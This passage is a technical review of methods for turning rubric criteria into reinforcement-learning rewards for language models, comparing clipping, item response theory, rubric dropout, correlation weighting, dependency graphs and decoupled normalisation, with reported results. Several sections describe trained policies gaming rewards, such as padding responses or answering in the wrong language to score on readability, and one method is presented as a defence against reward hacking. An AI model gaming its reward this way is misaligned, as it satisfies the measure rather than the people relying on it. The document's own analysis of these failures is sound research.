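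Clipping can miss an outlier in a group this small. If the communication score were above 10 instead of 9, the best split would put it in its own cluster, and clipping would leave it unchanged. This is much less likely in training, where eight responses and 31 criteria give 248 scores.

The method had the highest exact accuracy in all four combinations of judge and dataset, but its gains over raw scores were small. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it reached 77.2% on PointRubric (a gain of 8 of 417 groups) and 16.1% on RubricHub-6 (7 of 565). With Qwen3.6-27B, it reached 85.4% on PointRubric (2 of 417) and 42.1% on RubricHub-6 (29 of 565). Replacing Mistral-7B with the larger judge improved accuracy far more than replacing raw scores with the method.

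Most of the benefit of clipping comes from the upper limit. Clipping only the high scores led to correct rankings for 1,004 of the 1,964 groups, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends. Fan and colleagues keep the lower limit to protect against judges that give more extreme low scores.

GPT-4o labelled PointRubric, and model-based review produced the labels for RubricHub-6. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. The small improvements therefore show closer agreement with another model's labels, which may differ from those of human experts.

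### Equal, official and learned weights

PointRubric officially gives each mandatory constraint a weight of 3 and each quality criterion a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues compared these weights with equal and learned weights on the 521 test prompts. The correct order in this test follows the official total score, so the official weights should have an advantage.

The learned weights come from a network with only 609 parameters. It takes the judge's scores for a prompt and the type of each criterion, and outputs one weight per criterion. The researchers trained it on the labelled training prompts, penalising it when a better response didn't outscore a worse one by a large enough margin. The comparison also includes RLVR², a method that keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion. The table shows exact accuracy.

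| Score | Mistral-7B: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.8% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Binary | 30.7% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| Probability | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| RLVR² | 70.6% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Dual-center clipping | 80.2% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 82.9% |

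The official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten comparisons and made no difference in two, even though they define the correct answer. We would expect this if the judge's gains distort the weights, although most of the differences are only a few prompts. Learned weights helped in nine comparisons, but they require labelled responses and can overfit. Clipping doesn't always help either, since it slightly lowered accuracy with Qwen3.6-27B and equal weights.

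### Training on clipped scores

Fan and colleagues also used the scores as GRPO rewards to train Mistral-7B, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The training prompts were writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each. They trained each version with three random seeds and tested it on WritingBench, where a separate critic model grades the writing from 10 to 100.

| Reward | WritingBench, mean ± standard deviation |
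|---|---|
| No training | 43.32 |
| Raw scores | 45.83 ± 0.39 |
| Probabilities | 48.53 ± 0.42 |
| Dual-center clipping | 52.24 ± 0.26 |

The differences between methods are many times larger than the variation between seeds, and larger than expected from the ranking results. Raw scores and probabilities ranked responses about equally well, yet the policy trained on probabilities finished 2.7 points ahead. This is probably because GRPO uses the size of each reward as well as the order, so one very large raw score can give a response most of the group's positive advantage even when the ranking is correct.

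Clipping clearly helped in this setting, but the experiment covers only one small policy, one kind of task and one critic. It also includes no policy trained on binary scores, the most common kind of rubric reward, so a team that uses them can't tell from this result how much it would gain by switching.

### Rewards from item response theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the binary verdicts but replaces the weighted sum with item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. These models infer a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the rubric serves as the exam and the response as the student, and the response's inferred quality becomes the GRPO reward.

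The model has two parameters per criterion. Difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. Discrimination $a_k$ (unrelated to the baseline $a_k$ above) controls how steeply that chance rises with quality. A response of quality $z$ passes criterion $k$ with probability

$$P_k(z) = \Phi\big(a_k (z - b_k)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around zero. A network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works for criteria it hasn't encountered before. The researchers update this network during training with the verdicts on the policy's latest responses.

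Passing one more criterion always raises the reward, but the size of the increase depends on the other verdicts, so two responses with the same number of points can get different rewards. If the method used a logistic curve instead of $\Phi$, it would rank responses by an ordinary weighted sum, with the discriminations as weights.

The method would break the tie between y1 and y2, but not necessarily in favour of the accurate answer. If accuracy, completeness and communication have difficulties of 1, 0 and −1, and all the discriminations and the prior variance are 1, the accurate answer gets a reward of −0.25 and the wrong one 0.34. The order would reverse if accuracy were difficult enough. The model ignores the rubric's points, so accuracy counts for more only as far as it is better evidence of overall quality. The method has no parameter for how much a criterion matters to the patient,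 and a vital criterion can be easy to pass.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The average share of rubric points rose from 70.0% before training to 73.8% with the standard weighted sum and 75.5% with the new reward. The share of criteria met was also 1.7 points higher with the new reward than with the weighted sum. For two other policies, Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the differences in the share of criteria met were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so even the larger gain could partly be due to chance.

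Most of the model's predictive power seems to come from difficulty. The researchers hid one verdict at a time, predicted it from the others, and measured how often a met criterion received a higher predicted probability than a failed one. This happened 79.5% of the time with the full model and 79.4% of the time with every discrimination fixed at 1.

Another benefit of the method is that its policies wrote shorter responses on every dataset. Its difficulty and discrimination estimates also show which criteria are worth checking. Checking only the most informative half gave results within 0.1 points of those from the standard reward with all criteria checked.

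They also added artificial errors to the verdicts to see which reward stayed closest to its error-free version. The new reward did better when the errors affected only some of the criteria. A simple count of satisfied criteria did slightly better when errors affected all criteria at random or made the judge lenient towards long answers.

The model assumes that the verdicts are related only through a single overall quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the remaining dependence was between similarly worded criteria, which can reward a response more than once for the same merit.

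## Overlapping, correlated and dependent criteria

A weighted sum gives credit for each criterion separately, but criteria are often related. Two criteria are redundant if they are the same requirement in different words. They are correlated if they are different requirements but responses that meet one tend to meet the other. One criterion depends on another if giving credit for it makes sense only when the other is met. For example, it makes little sense to give credit for explaining a dose if the dose is wrong.

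Redundant criteria distort the weights directly. Suppose the example rubric lists the communication criterion three times, as "clear", "well organised" and "easy to follow", each with a weight of 0.2. The weights then add up to 1.4, so communication's share rises from 20% to 43% and accuracy's falls from 50% to 36%.

| Response | Criteria met | Reward, one copy | Advantage, one copy | Reward, three copies | Advantage, three copies |
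|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| y2 | Completeness, communication | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| y3 | Communication | 0.20 | −1.35 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| y4 | Completeness | 0.30 | −0.58 | 0.21 | −1.27 |

Training now discourages the only accurate answer and slightly encourages one that has nothing to offer but good writing.

### Deleting copies or dropping them at random

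The simplest way to deal with overlapping criteria is to edit the rubric. Yu and colleagues have several models draft a rubric for the same question, then ask a model to merge the drafts, keeping the items that most drafts share and deleting duplicates.

Criteria that only partly overlap are harder to delete. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a 16-item rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Three items concern the fact that the injury becomes rare after about age five. One requires the response to state this fact, another to give the anatomical reason, and another to include a section headed "Upper Age Limit". Deleting two would drop requirements that the third doesn't cover, but keeping all three rewards the same fact repeatedly.

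Their method keeps the whole rubric but, at each training step, leaves a random fraction $f$ of the criteria out of the reward, always using at least three. The same criteria apply to all responses in a rollout group, so their rewards remain comparable.

Dropping criteria independently often leaves at least one of several duplicates active, so their shared signal remains. If $r$ criteria always get the same verdict and each is dropped with probability $f$, the signal disappears with probability $f^r$. For three such criteria and $f = 0.5$, this is 12.5%. Removing exactly 15 of 30 criteria at random gives 11%. The researchers therefore also tested block dropout, which removes related criteria together, so the signal disappears with probability $f$, here 50%.

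To build the blocks, they convert the text of each criterion to a vector and link criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. This is only a rough test of redundancy. For example, in a rubric about rolling a die, the criteria for listing the six possible outcomes and for using correct terminology are in the same block.

Neither kind of dropout corrects the shares in the example. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantage under dropout is simply $1-f$ times the advantage under the full rubric, so communication still has 43% of the weight on average. What changes is how reliable the signal is. With independent dropout, the variance that dropout adds to the advantage of response $i$ is

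$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2,$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's mean verdict. The noise is largest when an advantage rests on one heavy criterion, and smaller when many criteria contribute to it. Dropping three identical criteria as a block triples their contribution to this variance. A trick that satisfies only those criteria then earns a less dependable reward, which is why Yang, Guo and colleagues present the method as a defence against reward hacking. They regard the variance argument as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

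They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the models on other benchmarks. Without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model kept rising, while Claude's rose and then fell, dropping 21.5 points from the peak on the science test. Dropout helped mainly by reducing this decline. It also raised the peak by about two points on the science test, but barely changed it on the medical test.

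Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested independent dropout separately, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. For both papers, the table gives scores averaged over training steps 400 to 600.

| Experiment | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Guo and colleagues, 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
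| | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Xia and colleagues, 4B | HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| | ResearchQA | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| | Arena-Hard v2.0 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

Two groups found that ordinary dropout helps, which makes its benefit fairly convincing. The evidence for block dropout is weaker. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. Five of these comparisons use one run per method. The sixth, on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, uses two, with block dropout scoring 25.9 and 25.1 and independent dropout scoring 23.1 and 26.2. The reported gain of 2.8 compares 25.9 with 23.1, but the average gain over both pairs is only about 0.9. Since two runs of the same method can differ by 3.1 points, most of the reported gains could individually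 be due to chance, although it is encouraging that all six favour block dropout.

### Weighting by correlation

Criteria can overlap in the scores they produce without overlapping in their wording. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, therefore calculate weights from the responses themselves. For each group of eight responses, the method does the following:

1. A judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion. A response's win rate on a criterion is its share of wins over the other seven, with ties counting as half a win.
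2. The algorithm rescales each criterion's win rates to run from 0 to 1, then calculates their standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and their correlation $\rho_{k\ell}$ with every other criterion.
3. It gives criterion $k$ a weight proportional to $\sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the responses clearly and if the other criteria don't already separate them in the same way.
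4. It mixes these weights with the importance weights in the rubric. A least-squares rule sets the proportions separately for each group.
5. It scales each criterion's original win rates by their overall size and applies the mixed weights. It then measures each response's distance $D^-$ from the worst observed value on every criterion and $D^+$ from the best. The reward is $D^-/(D^+ + D^-)$.

If the judge's comparisons agree with the verdicts in the four-response example, step 3 gives accuracy 35% of the weight and the other two criteria 33% each. With three copies of communication, the copies together get 44%, which is less than the 60% they would get if all five criteria had equal weights but more than the 33% a single copy gets. The formula gives each copy no credit for its relation to the other copies, but full credit for differing from accuracy and completeness. Step 4 then reintroduces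 the rubric's own weights, which also count communication three times.

The correction can also be tiny. In the paper's worked example, a prompt for a love poem, the rubric's original weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The mixture gives these weights 84% of the influence, and the final weights are 0.29, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20.

Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with three to five criteria each. The trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO with one overall score per response. Much of this gain comes from comparing responses in pairs, since their method averaged only 57.9 when the judge scored each response separately. With pairwise comparisons, the rubric's own weights alone gave 60.2, and weights based on entropy, which measures spread but not correlation, gave 61.5. Accounting for correlation might therefore add about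 1.5 points, but the full method also measures spread differently, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs. The same model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmarks.

Whitening is a more thorough way to handle correlation. It transforms the scores into uncorrelated ones before adding them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, justify it with an upper bound on the probability that a weighted rubric picks the worse of two responses. The bound shrinks as

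$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

grows, where $\mu_k$ measures how well criterion $k$ tracks the true preference and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. Two equally good criteria with independent errors double this ratio compared with one. An exact copy leaves it unchanged, because it doubles the signal and the error together.

Finding the best weights would require $\mu$, and hence labelled preferences. The researchers instead whiten the scores, multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and weight the results equally. Three copies of a criterion that are uncorrelated with everything else then count about 1.7 times as much as one criterion, rather than three times. On JudgeBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, whitening picked the better response in 73.3% of 350 pairs, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights from a language model. The lead over the language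 model's weights is only about three pairs, but whitening also came first in the other three combinations of judge and benchmark.

### What a measured correlation reflects

MatrixReward estimates its correlations separately for each prompt from only eight responses. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.5 in a sample of eight is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. This range is only a rough guide because the win rates in a group depend on one another. The formula computes the weights directly from these noisy correlations, so the weights for a prompt can be quite different the next time it is used in training.

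Whitening needs even more data. The rubrics of Shen, Qiu and colleagues grow to about 20 criteria, and inverting a covariance matrix for 20 criteria requires either more than 20 responses or a statistical correction. Xia and colleagues make estimation easier by sorting the criteria into a few dimensions shared by all prompts and using one covariance matrix for them. Rubric Dropout's blocks avoid the problem because they depend only on the text of the criteria.

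More responses would reduce the noise but wouldn't explain why two criteria are correlated. One possible reason is the judge's halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined this effect in twelve language models that graded essays. The raw correlations between their scores for different qualities averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the model, but this is largely because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical correction for the essays' quality, the mean correlation was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. The remaining correlation is better evidence of halo, though the correction may also have removed some real differences.

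The way a team runs its judge can affect how much the scores for different criteria depend on each other. Chen and colleagues' survey reports that listing more dimensions gives judgements more ways to interfere with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models judge one criterion at a time by default, partly to avoid halo. Yang, Guo and colleagues and Xia and colleagues submit all the criteria at once to save money. MatrixReward allows both methods, and judging all criteria in one request cut token use by 74% but lowered the average benchmark score by 0.8 points.

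The choice of prompts also affects how correlated the criteria are. If a dataset mixes easy and hard prompts, responses will meet most criteria on the easy prompts and few on the hard ones, so even unrelated criteria will be correlated across the dataset. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, and this correlation may not exist among those.

Correlations also change with the policy. If the policy learns a template that satisfies both "well organised" and "lists the risks", those criteria become correlated until it learns to meet one without the other. In the four-response example, accuracy and communication have a correlation of −0.58, but only because the one accurate response happened to be badly written.

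Two criteria can be truly correlated and both still be necessary. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded 210 attempts on five criteria, and the scores for data integrity and correct execution had a correlation of 0.74. The pattern of scores suggested two or three underlying qualities rather than five, but every criterion still added information to the decision to accept or reject the work. Removing shared variation can therefore remove part of what people mean by quality. Shen, Liu and colleagues give this explanation for why MatrixReward scored 61.1 instead of 63.0 when they adjusted the distances for correlation as well as the weights.

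### Criteria that compete

Some criteria conflict. A longer medical answer can cover more of the required points, but it is less concise. If most of the weight is on content, a policy can raise its total reward by giving up conciseness.

Xia and colleagues observed this in a chat policy. Its total rubric reward kept rising while its score on conciseness criteria steadily fell, and its responses grew by 38% between steps 400 and 600. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, improved at first, then declined.

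They also report that factual reliability and communication style declined after whitening. This is weaker evidence than the conciseness scores. Their whitening takes the dimensions in order and subtracts from each score the part that the earlier ones predict. If the earlier scores improve and communication stays the same, the whitened communication score can fall even though the writing is no worse. The original communication score had stagnated rather than fallen.

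MatrixReward gives competing criteria extra weight. A correlation of −1 contributes 2 to the sum in its formula, compared with 1 for no correlation and 0 for a perfect positive one. This could keep conciseness from being outweighed by a large group of content criteria. But a perverse or badly judged criterion may well be negatively correlated with the good ones, and it would then gain weight too. A larger weight also does not remove the conflict between the updates that would raise the score on each criterion.

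### Credit that depends on another criterion

Correlation also doesn't show which criterion depends on which. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GEAR, a method that represents these dependencies in a graph. Before training, GEAR builds a graph for each rubric, with arrows from conditions to the criteria that rely on them. For example, a criterion for using evidence well might rely on one for getting the facts right. A penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer might apply only if the response gives clinical advice.

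Each arrow has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's score that remains if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. With $p_i$ for the judge's original score on criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

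where $j$ runs over the conditions of criterion $i$. The reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight.

Suppose accuracy is a strong prerequisite for completeness in the four-response example. The complete but wrong answer y2 keeps only 20% of its completeness credit, so its reward is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.26. The accurate answer y1 still earns 0.50, so the two answers no longer tie. If the judge assigns a 70% probability that an answer is accurate, the answer keeps 76% of its completeness credit. Hard gating turns each condition into a yes-or-no test, so it would keep or remove all of that credit.

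Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, three times for each method, and changed only how they combined the scores. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 prompts | 56.7 / 54.1 | 54.6 / 53.0 | 62.9 / 62.5 |
| WritingBench | 74.1 / 76.2 | 72.5 / 72.7 | 79.6 / 82.4 |
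| PLawBench (legal reasoning) | 68.4 / 69.5 | 65.0 / 66.7 | 75.2 / 76.9 |

The gains of 5.5 to 8.4 points don't seem to come merely from reducing some scores. With randomly rearranged arrows, the Qwen policy scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the weighted sum's score. GEAR also led by 5.4 to 6.3 points under each benchmark's own grading method, and people preferred its responses in 72.9% of the blind comparisons that weren't ties.

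The researchers achieved about half of GEAR's gain with a much simpler change, writing the conditions into the dependent criteria and keeping the weighted sum. This raised the average across both policies and all three tests from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A team that doesn't want to maintain graphs could start with this change.

In 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR reduced the credit given to criteria whose conditions had failed from 0.082 to 0.010 per case, measured as a share of the rubric's positive weight. But it also removed credit that responses deserved. Where the conditions held, it kept 65% of the dependent credit, compared with 23% for hard gating. In a larger automatic check, GEAR kept only 27%. One likely reason is that a criterion with several conditions, or a chain of them, can lose credit through another condition even when the one being checked is met.

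A language model generates the graph. Two people checked 180 of its arrows and accepted 91.7%, but they did not look for missing ones. The method has no arrows for criteria that compete or are alternatives to each other. It also does not detect duplicates, so three versions of the communication criterion would still count three times.

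## Combining rewards, advantages or gradients

Most of the rules so far add up the criteria before GRPO compares the responses. A team can also add them later. It can normalise each criterion's scores within the rollout group and add the resulting advantages, or it can calculate a separate policy gradient for each criterion and combine those. (A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise an objective fastest.)

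The order matters because GRPO divides by a standard deviation. Normalising and then adding gives different advantages from adding and then normalising.

### Variance in a raw sum

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence on the update as the correlation between the reward and the advantage. When GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, and the group is very large, the correlation for reward $i$ is

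$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so the reward that varies most dominates. The researchers simulate two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

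In a weighted sum, $w_i\sigma_i$ takes the place of $\sigma_i$. If a share $p$ of the responses meets a yes-or-no criterion, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of them meet it and 0.24 when one in 16 does. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and one response in 16 is accurate, while completeness has a weight of 0.3 and half the responses are complete. Accuracy then contributes 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and completeness 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so completeness has more influence on the update despite its lower weight.

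Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When they added the raw rewards, Llama-3.2-3B's Japanese translations rose in readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but fell in accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

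When the researchers normalised each reward separately, accuracy and readability both rose slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69, and the preference rate was 68.8%. Separate normalisation also had the highest preference rate in the other four combinations of model and target language. Gains in the two rewards can't explain all of these preferences, however. GPT-4o-mini preferred Qwen2.5-3B's Japanese translations 88.8% of the time, although the model's scores had barely moved from their starting values.

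### Normalising before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add a further step to this idea. Their algorithm, published in January 2026, works as follows:

1. For each prompt, it scores every response in the group on every reward.
2. It subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by that reward's group standard deviation, which gives one advantage $A_k$ per reward.
3. It adds these advantages with the stated weights, $\sum_k w_k A_k$.
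4. It normalises the sums again, this time over all responses to all prompts in the batch.

Steps 2 and 3 are decoupled normalisation. MO-GRPO consists of these two steps with equal weights. Step 4 stops the advantages from growing as a team adds more rewards. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge without it.

For the four-response example, the table shows the advantages after steps 2 and 3 next to GRPO's.

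| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication | Weighted sum | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| y2 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| y3 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.39 | −1.35 |
| y4 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.19 | −0.58 |

The accurate answer y1 now beats the complete but wrong answer y2. Step 4 doesn't change this, because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. (The batch mean is already zero.)

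Within one group, decoupled normalisation is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of $w_k/\sigma_k$. Only one of the four responses is accurate, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the other two criteria each have 0.5. Dividing the weights by these standard deviations raises accuracy's share of the total weight from 50% to 54%, which breaks the tie.

The tie breaks towards accuracy because accuracy is rare in this group. If y4 had been accurate instead of complete, completeness would have been the rare success, and the wrong answer y2 would have won by 0.22 to 0.13. Giving more credit to rare successes makes sense if they show the policy something it can't yet do reliably. But rarely met criteria aren't necessarily important, and a rubric can contain some that few users care about.

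Decoupled normalisation also preserves some information about how far one response outscores another. Liu and colleagues consider a group of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −1 and 1 whether the better one leads on one reward or on both. Decoupled normalisation gives −1 and 1 if it leads on one reward, and −2 and 2 if it leads on both.

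The method doesn't break every tie. If the group contained only y1 and y2, all three criteria would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and both responses would again get an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. They write that their method gives these responses non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel. The method can break a tie between equal sums only if the criteria have different standard deviations within the group.

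Whether such ties need breaking is also debatable. If the weights express how much accuracy is worth relative to completeness and communication, two responses with equal weighted sums are equally good, and equal advantages are correct. The case for decoupling is stronger when the weights are rough guesses or the scores are on arbitrary scales. Multiplying all scores for one criterion by 10 leaves its normalised advantages unchanged, so decoupling removes differences in scale between judges' scores, but not differences in reliability.

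### Rare failures and noisy scores

The formula amplifies rare failures as much as rare successes. Suppose 15 of 16 responses communicate well. The one that doesn't gets a normalised communication score of −3.87, and the others get 0.26 each. With a weight of 0.2, failing this criterion lowers the combined score by 0.83 relative to passing it. If half the responses are accurate, failing accuracy, which has a weight of 0.5, lowers the combined score by 1.00. Communication then matters almost as much as accuracy, even though its weight is only two-fifths as large.

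This is useful if the sixteenth response really is badly written, but if the judge made a mistake, the policy learns to avoid a good response. Such mistakes matter more as a criterion approaches saturation, because almost all the remaining failures may then be the judge's errors.

Continuous scores can make this worse. In a group of 16, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no criterion is either zero, in which case the criterion drops out, or at least 0.24. A continuous score has no such minimum, so normalisation, like the rescaling that Yu and colleagues use, can greatly enlarge small differences that are only noise.

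Decoupling also does not correct for overlapping criteria. With three copies of the communication criterion, the accurate answer y1 gets an advantage of −0.03 and the wrong answer y2 gets 0.61. The copies give each answer the same score, so their normalised scores add up just as their raw scores did.

### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required output format. They trained each version five times. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

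In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of up to 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, and then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | No training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

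GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but neither method matched the untrained models' accuracy. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. With a third reward for bug-free code, GDPO had about the same pass rates as GRPO on four programming benchmarks and produced fewer bugs and overlong responses on each.

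The length reward was much easier to earn than the accuracy reward, and moderately lowering its weight had little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed GDPO's share of overlong AIME responses by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving length credit only to correct answers. GDPO's accuracy on AIME then rose to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. This change helped accuracy more than decoupling alone did.

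Software checked all of these rewards. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) is closer to rubric training because it used model judges with continuous scores. It trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to describe images, with rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing.

| Version | DCScore (correctness and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness) | CapArena (preference) | Words or tokens per caption |
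|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Raw sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Decoupled | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Training with the raw sum made the model worse on every test. Its captions also became shorter, which may have reduced both false statements and coverage. The large differences suggest that decoupling can matter a great deal with model-judged rewards. But this experiment has only three rewards, which are the same for every image, whereas a rubric may contain 20 or 30 criteria specific to one prompt.

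Normalising rewards separately can't fix a bad reward. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without using correct answers, rewarding agreement among a model's sampled answers and the model's confidence. When the two rewards were added without normalisation, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Normalising each reward reduced the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated at around step 240. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty that limited changes to a small set of tokens.

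### Putting the variance back

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, argue that rewards with higher variance carry a stronger learning signal and should count for more. Their method, published in May 2026, starts from the separately normalised advantages but multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the current group:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}.$$

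Multiplying $A_k$ by $\sigma_k$ undoes the division in step 2 of GDPO, although Jiang, Song and colleagues present the method as adaptive weighting. The numerator is therefore the ordinary weighted sum minus its group mean. In the four-response example, the advantages are 0.27, 0.27, −0.38 and −0.16, so the first two responses are tied again.

DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group as GRPO does on a weighted sum, and differs only in how strongly the whole group affects the update. It divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which is at least as large as the standard deviation of the total that GRPO uses. The two are equal if the rewards are perfectly correlated, and DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO on prompts where the rewards conflict. In the example, where accurate answers score badly on the other criteria, DVAO's advantages are 28% of GRPO's.

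This small change did well in the researchers' own experiments. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and length. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, followed by the average share of responses within the length limit.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% / 90.4% | 33.3% / 94.3% |
| Raw sum | 39.0% / 96.4% | 46.3% / 98.7% |
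| Decoupled, without the batch step | 38.8% / 96.2% | 45.4% / 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% / 97.8% | 14.7% / 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.2% / 99.9% | 47.5% / 99.9% |

GDPO's collapse is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. The batch step or its implementation is the more likely cause, because decoupling without that step did almost as well as the raw sum. A less likely explanation is that decoupling amplified a nearly constant reward, since over 90% of responses met the length limit before training. The pattern reversed on tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, where GDPO reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the raw sum and 44.3% for decoupling without the batch step. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, and these reversals suggest that the variation may be large. DVAO had the highest accuracy of the four multi-reward methods in all four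 settings.

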